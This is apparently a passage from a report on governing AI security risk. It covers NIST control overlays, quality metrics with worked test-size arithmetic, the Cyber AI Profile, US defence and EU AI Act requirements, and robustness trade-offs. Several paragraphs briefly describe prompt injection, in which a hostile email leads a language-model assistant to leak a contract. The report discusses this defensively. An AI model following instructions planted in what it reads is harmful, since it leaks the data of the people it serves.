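The outline works through 11 example controls, six of which are outside the moderate baseline. NIST keeps the wording of all 11 requirements but adds an explanation to each one and a suggested timing for vulnerability scanning. It also lists 48 other controls it might include, ranging from checks on input data to automatic voltage regulation. If the final overlay looks like this, it will mostly explain how to apply existing requirements to AI.

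Each example lists the taxonomy numbers of the attacks it addresses, so an agency worried about one attack can find the relevant controls, but it can't tell how much any of them would reduce the attack's success rate. Agencies could add this information by recording the success rate with and without each control.

NIST suggests detecting unauthorised commands by checking input, much as software identifies SQL injection. That may work for a model that reads sensor data in a fixed format, but carrying the advice over to the overlay for generative AI would be risky. It would give false reassurance about the email assistant because, as David C warned, a language model has no reliable boundary between commands and data.

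The agency will have to wait for an overlay that fits its assistant. NIST hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June, with the series to be completed in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), but did not change documents it had already issued. By early December, the project page listed no draft later than the January outline.

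### One control in detail

The control that comes closest to using a measured success rate is SA-15(01), Quality Metrics. It requires developers to define measures of quality at the start of development and to provide evidence that the product meets them. In the outline, NIST suggests that the metrics could include benchmarks for resilience against known kinds of attack, and it doesn't expect organisations to deploy a model that fails them. For the model that screens résumés, an agency's entry might look like this, with an invented metric in the last row:

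| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SA-15(01), Quality Metrics |
| In the moderate baseline? | No |
| Stages of the life cycle | Model training, model deployment |
| Assumption | The same metrics apply whether the agency or a supplier builds the model |
| Attack | NISTAML.022 (evasion) |
| Agency's metric | Fewer than 0.5% of unqualified applicants who alter their résumés get past the model, with 95% confidence |

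If no attacks succeed, testers need about 600 independent altered résumés to show that a model meets this metric. But a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would pass this test only 55% of the time, because a single successful attack fails it. If the testers use about 950 résumés and allow one successful attack, they get the same confidence, and the same model passes 75% of the time. The larger test therefore protects the supplier of a good model as well as the agency.

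In NIST's example, the organisation updates the model after it learns which applicants did well. Each new version needs its own test. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing any one test, but if the supplier submits 12 versions that are no better, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. The agency should therefore ask for the results of every test, including the failures.

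The agency should choose its limit, 0.5% in this example, based on the loss that successful attacks would cause. Suppose 200 unqualified people a year alter their résumés, and each one who gets past the model is caught in an interview that costs the agency $500. With a limit of 0.5%, the agency loses at most $500 a year. A limit of 10% raises the maximum to $10,000, which may be less than the price of a more resistant model. If the model were instead used to control entry to a secure building, even 0.5% might be far too high.

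NIST's wording covers only "known attack types", so passing is a reasonable minimum for deployment but doesn't estimate how the model will perform against applicants who study it.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also adapting the CSF to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the framework's outcomes and adds considerations about securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The first of these is the one relevant to adversarial attacks.

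For the outcome on calculating risk, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile says that organisations should treat AI differently from other software because its behaviour is less predictable. It leaves the method of calculation to the organisation. Wilson Elser's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises organisations to standardise how they calculate AI risk and to revisit their risk tolerance and assessments more often.

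Revisiting the tolerance is sensible if the organisation's circumstances have changed. However, Megas and colleagues also advise organisations to adjust their tolerance as threats evolve, which could be a mistake. If attackers find a better injection, the agency's expected loss rises, but its ability to absorb a loss stays the same. Raising the tolerance to match the new estimate would let the agency continue as before while its risk increased. The agency should normally update the estimate and leave the tolerance alone.

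The draft, which received more than 1,400 comments, also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) explains why the agency now prefers to drop the priorities. Hospitals and shops have different needs, the ranking might conflict with those in other profiles, and today's urgent task may soon be routine. A security team could also struggle to get money for something vital to its organisation if NIST had given it the lowest priority. These are good reasons. Without the priorities, an organisation would have no rough ranking to copy, so its own loss estimates would matter more.

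NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November 2026 and showed no newer draft.

### The US defence department

The defence department has its own version of the RMF process. In July 2025 it published an AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which helps staff apply that process to AI systems, much as NIST's overlays are meant to do for civilian agencies.

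Two months later, the department announced that a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct would replace the process. It said the old process relied too heavily on static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and emphasises automation and continuous monitoring.

Continuous monitoring should suit AI systems, whose behaviour can change between scheduled reviews. But it only improves on a checklist completed every three years if staff monitor the right things. A dashboard that confirms every minute that the mail filter is running doesn't show how many hostile emails get past it.

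Congress added AI-specific requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the department to write a policy on AI security that addresses threats such as prompt injection and model extraction. Section 1513 calls for a security framework, built on existing cybersecurity frameworks, for the AI that the department buys. The act leaves the department to decide what attack success rate is acceptable.

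### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is no more specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, but it sets no maximum success rate for these attacks.

Buyers may still get some figures, because Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. But two providers' figures may not be comparable unless their tests used the same threat model and number of attempts. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make the figures comparable.

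Any common threshold would probably have to come from technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A single permitted attack success rate for all high-risk systems would be hard to defend, since a limit that suits résumé screening could be disastrous in border control. A standard could more usefully specify how to test and what to record.

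### Extending the RMF or building something new

Two of NIST's statements can both be true, although they seem to conflict. One is that agencies can apply the RMF to any system without modification. The other, from Megas and colleagues, is that organisations should calculate AI risk differently. The agency followed the usual seven steps with its email assistant, but it needed success rates in the assess step and new triggers in the monitor step, which it might not have needed for an ordinary mail server.

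Most of the people NIST consulted about the Cyber AI Profile seem to prefer this approach. NIST reports that they have consistently felt strongly that the profile should build on existing practice and not create something new for AI. Much of that practice applies directly to AI. For example, encrypting a model's parameters is no different from encrypting any other stored data. But some commenters pointed out that prompt attacks, theft of model parameters and risks from training data go beyond what standard controls cover.

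Ee and colleagues, writing about the developers of the most advanced models, also recommended adapting existing frameworks. They observed in 2023 that AI had no equivalent of the SP 800-53 catalogue and called for one. NIST's overlays would partly meet that need by reusing SP 800-53, and NIST has invited suggestions for controls that the catalogue doesn't yet contain.

A separate framework would also split responsibility for a single attack. When a hostile email gets a model to leak a contract, the model has followed a stranger's instruction, and the file system has given the model a document it didn't need. If one official accepted the model's risk and another accepted the file system's, each might assume the other had dealt with the theft. The defence department's complaint about checklists doesn't favour a separate framework either, because it applies to ordinary software as much as to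 AI.

AI Village's *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, a member's personal response written around 2022, argues that a model which resists adversarial attacks is often less secure from the organisation's point of view. Training a model to resist them usually makes it less accurate. According to the response, a malware detector needs 99.99% accuracy to be usable, because below that level false alarms overwhelm the people who check them. This objection applies to any framework that tells organisations to make their models robust.

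Suppose a detector scans a million harmless files a day and analysts can check 200 alarms a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, they get 100 false alarms and can check them all. At 0.1%, they get 1,000 and have to ignore at least 800 alarms, which could include real malware. An attacker would benefit from the unchecked alarms even if each piece of malware was harder to disguise.

The author proposes measuring two other things: how long a model lasts before someone bypasses it, and how quickly the organisation responds. If the average time to a bypass is T and the average time from the bypass to a working repair is R, attackers can get past the model for a share of the time equal to

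R ÷ (T + R).

A detector that lasts 90 days and takes three days to repair is open to attack about 3% of the time. A more robust one that lasts 150 days but takes 30 days to retrain is open to attack 17% of the time. The paper also claims that training for robustness can shorten the time to a bypass, but gives no measurements.

The objection is strongest for spam and malware detectors, which their owners retrain every few weeks. The agency can't retrain its supplier's language model, so its response time for the model may be months. But it can switch off the assistant's access to files within minutes, which makes R small for the theft of contracts even if the model remains easy to deceive.

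This is an argument against requiring robustness for its own sake, and agencies can accommodate it within the RMF. An agency that selects controls by their effect on expected loss would count the losses from false alarms and slow repairs, and would choose the less robust detector whenever it led to smaller losses. Quality metrics like the one for SA-15(01) are the danger, because a supplier could meet a strict limit on evasion with an unusable detector. An agency that sets such a limit should also set one for false alarms and put a maximum response time in the supplier's contract.
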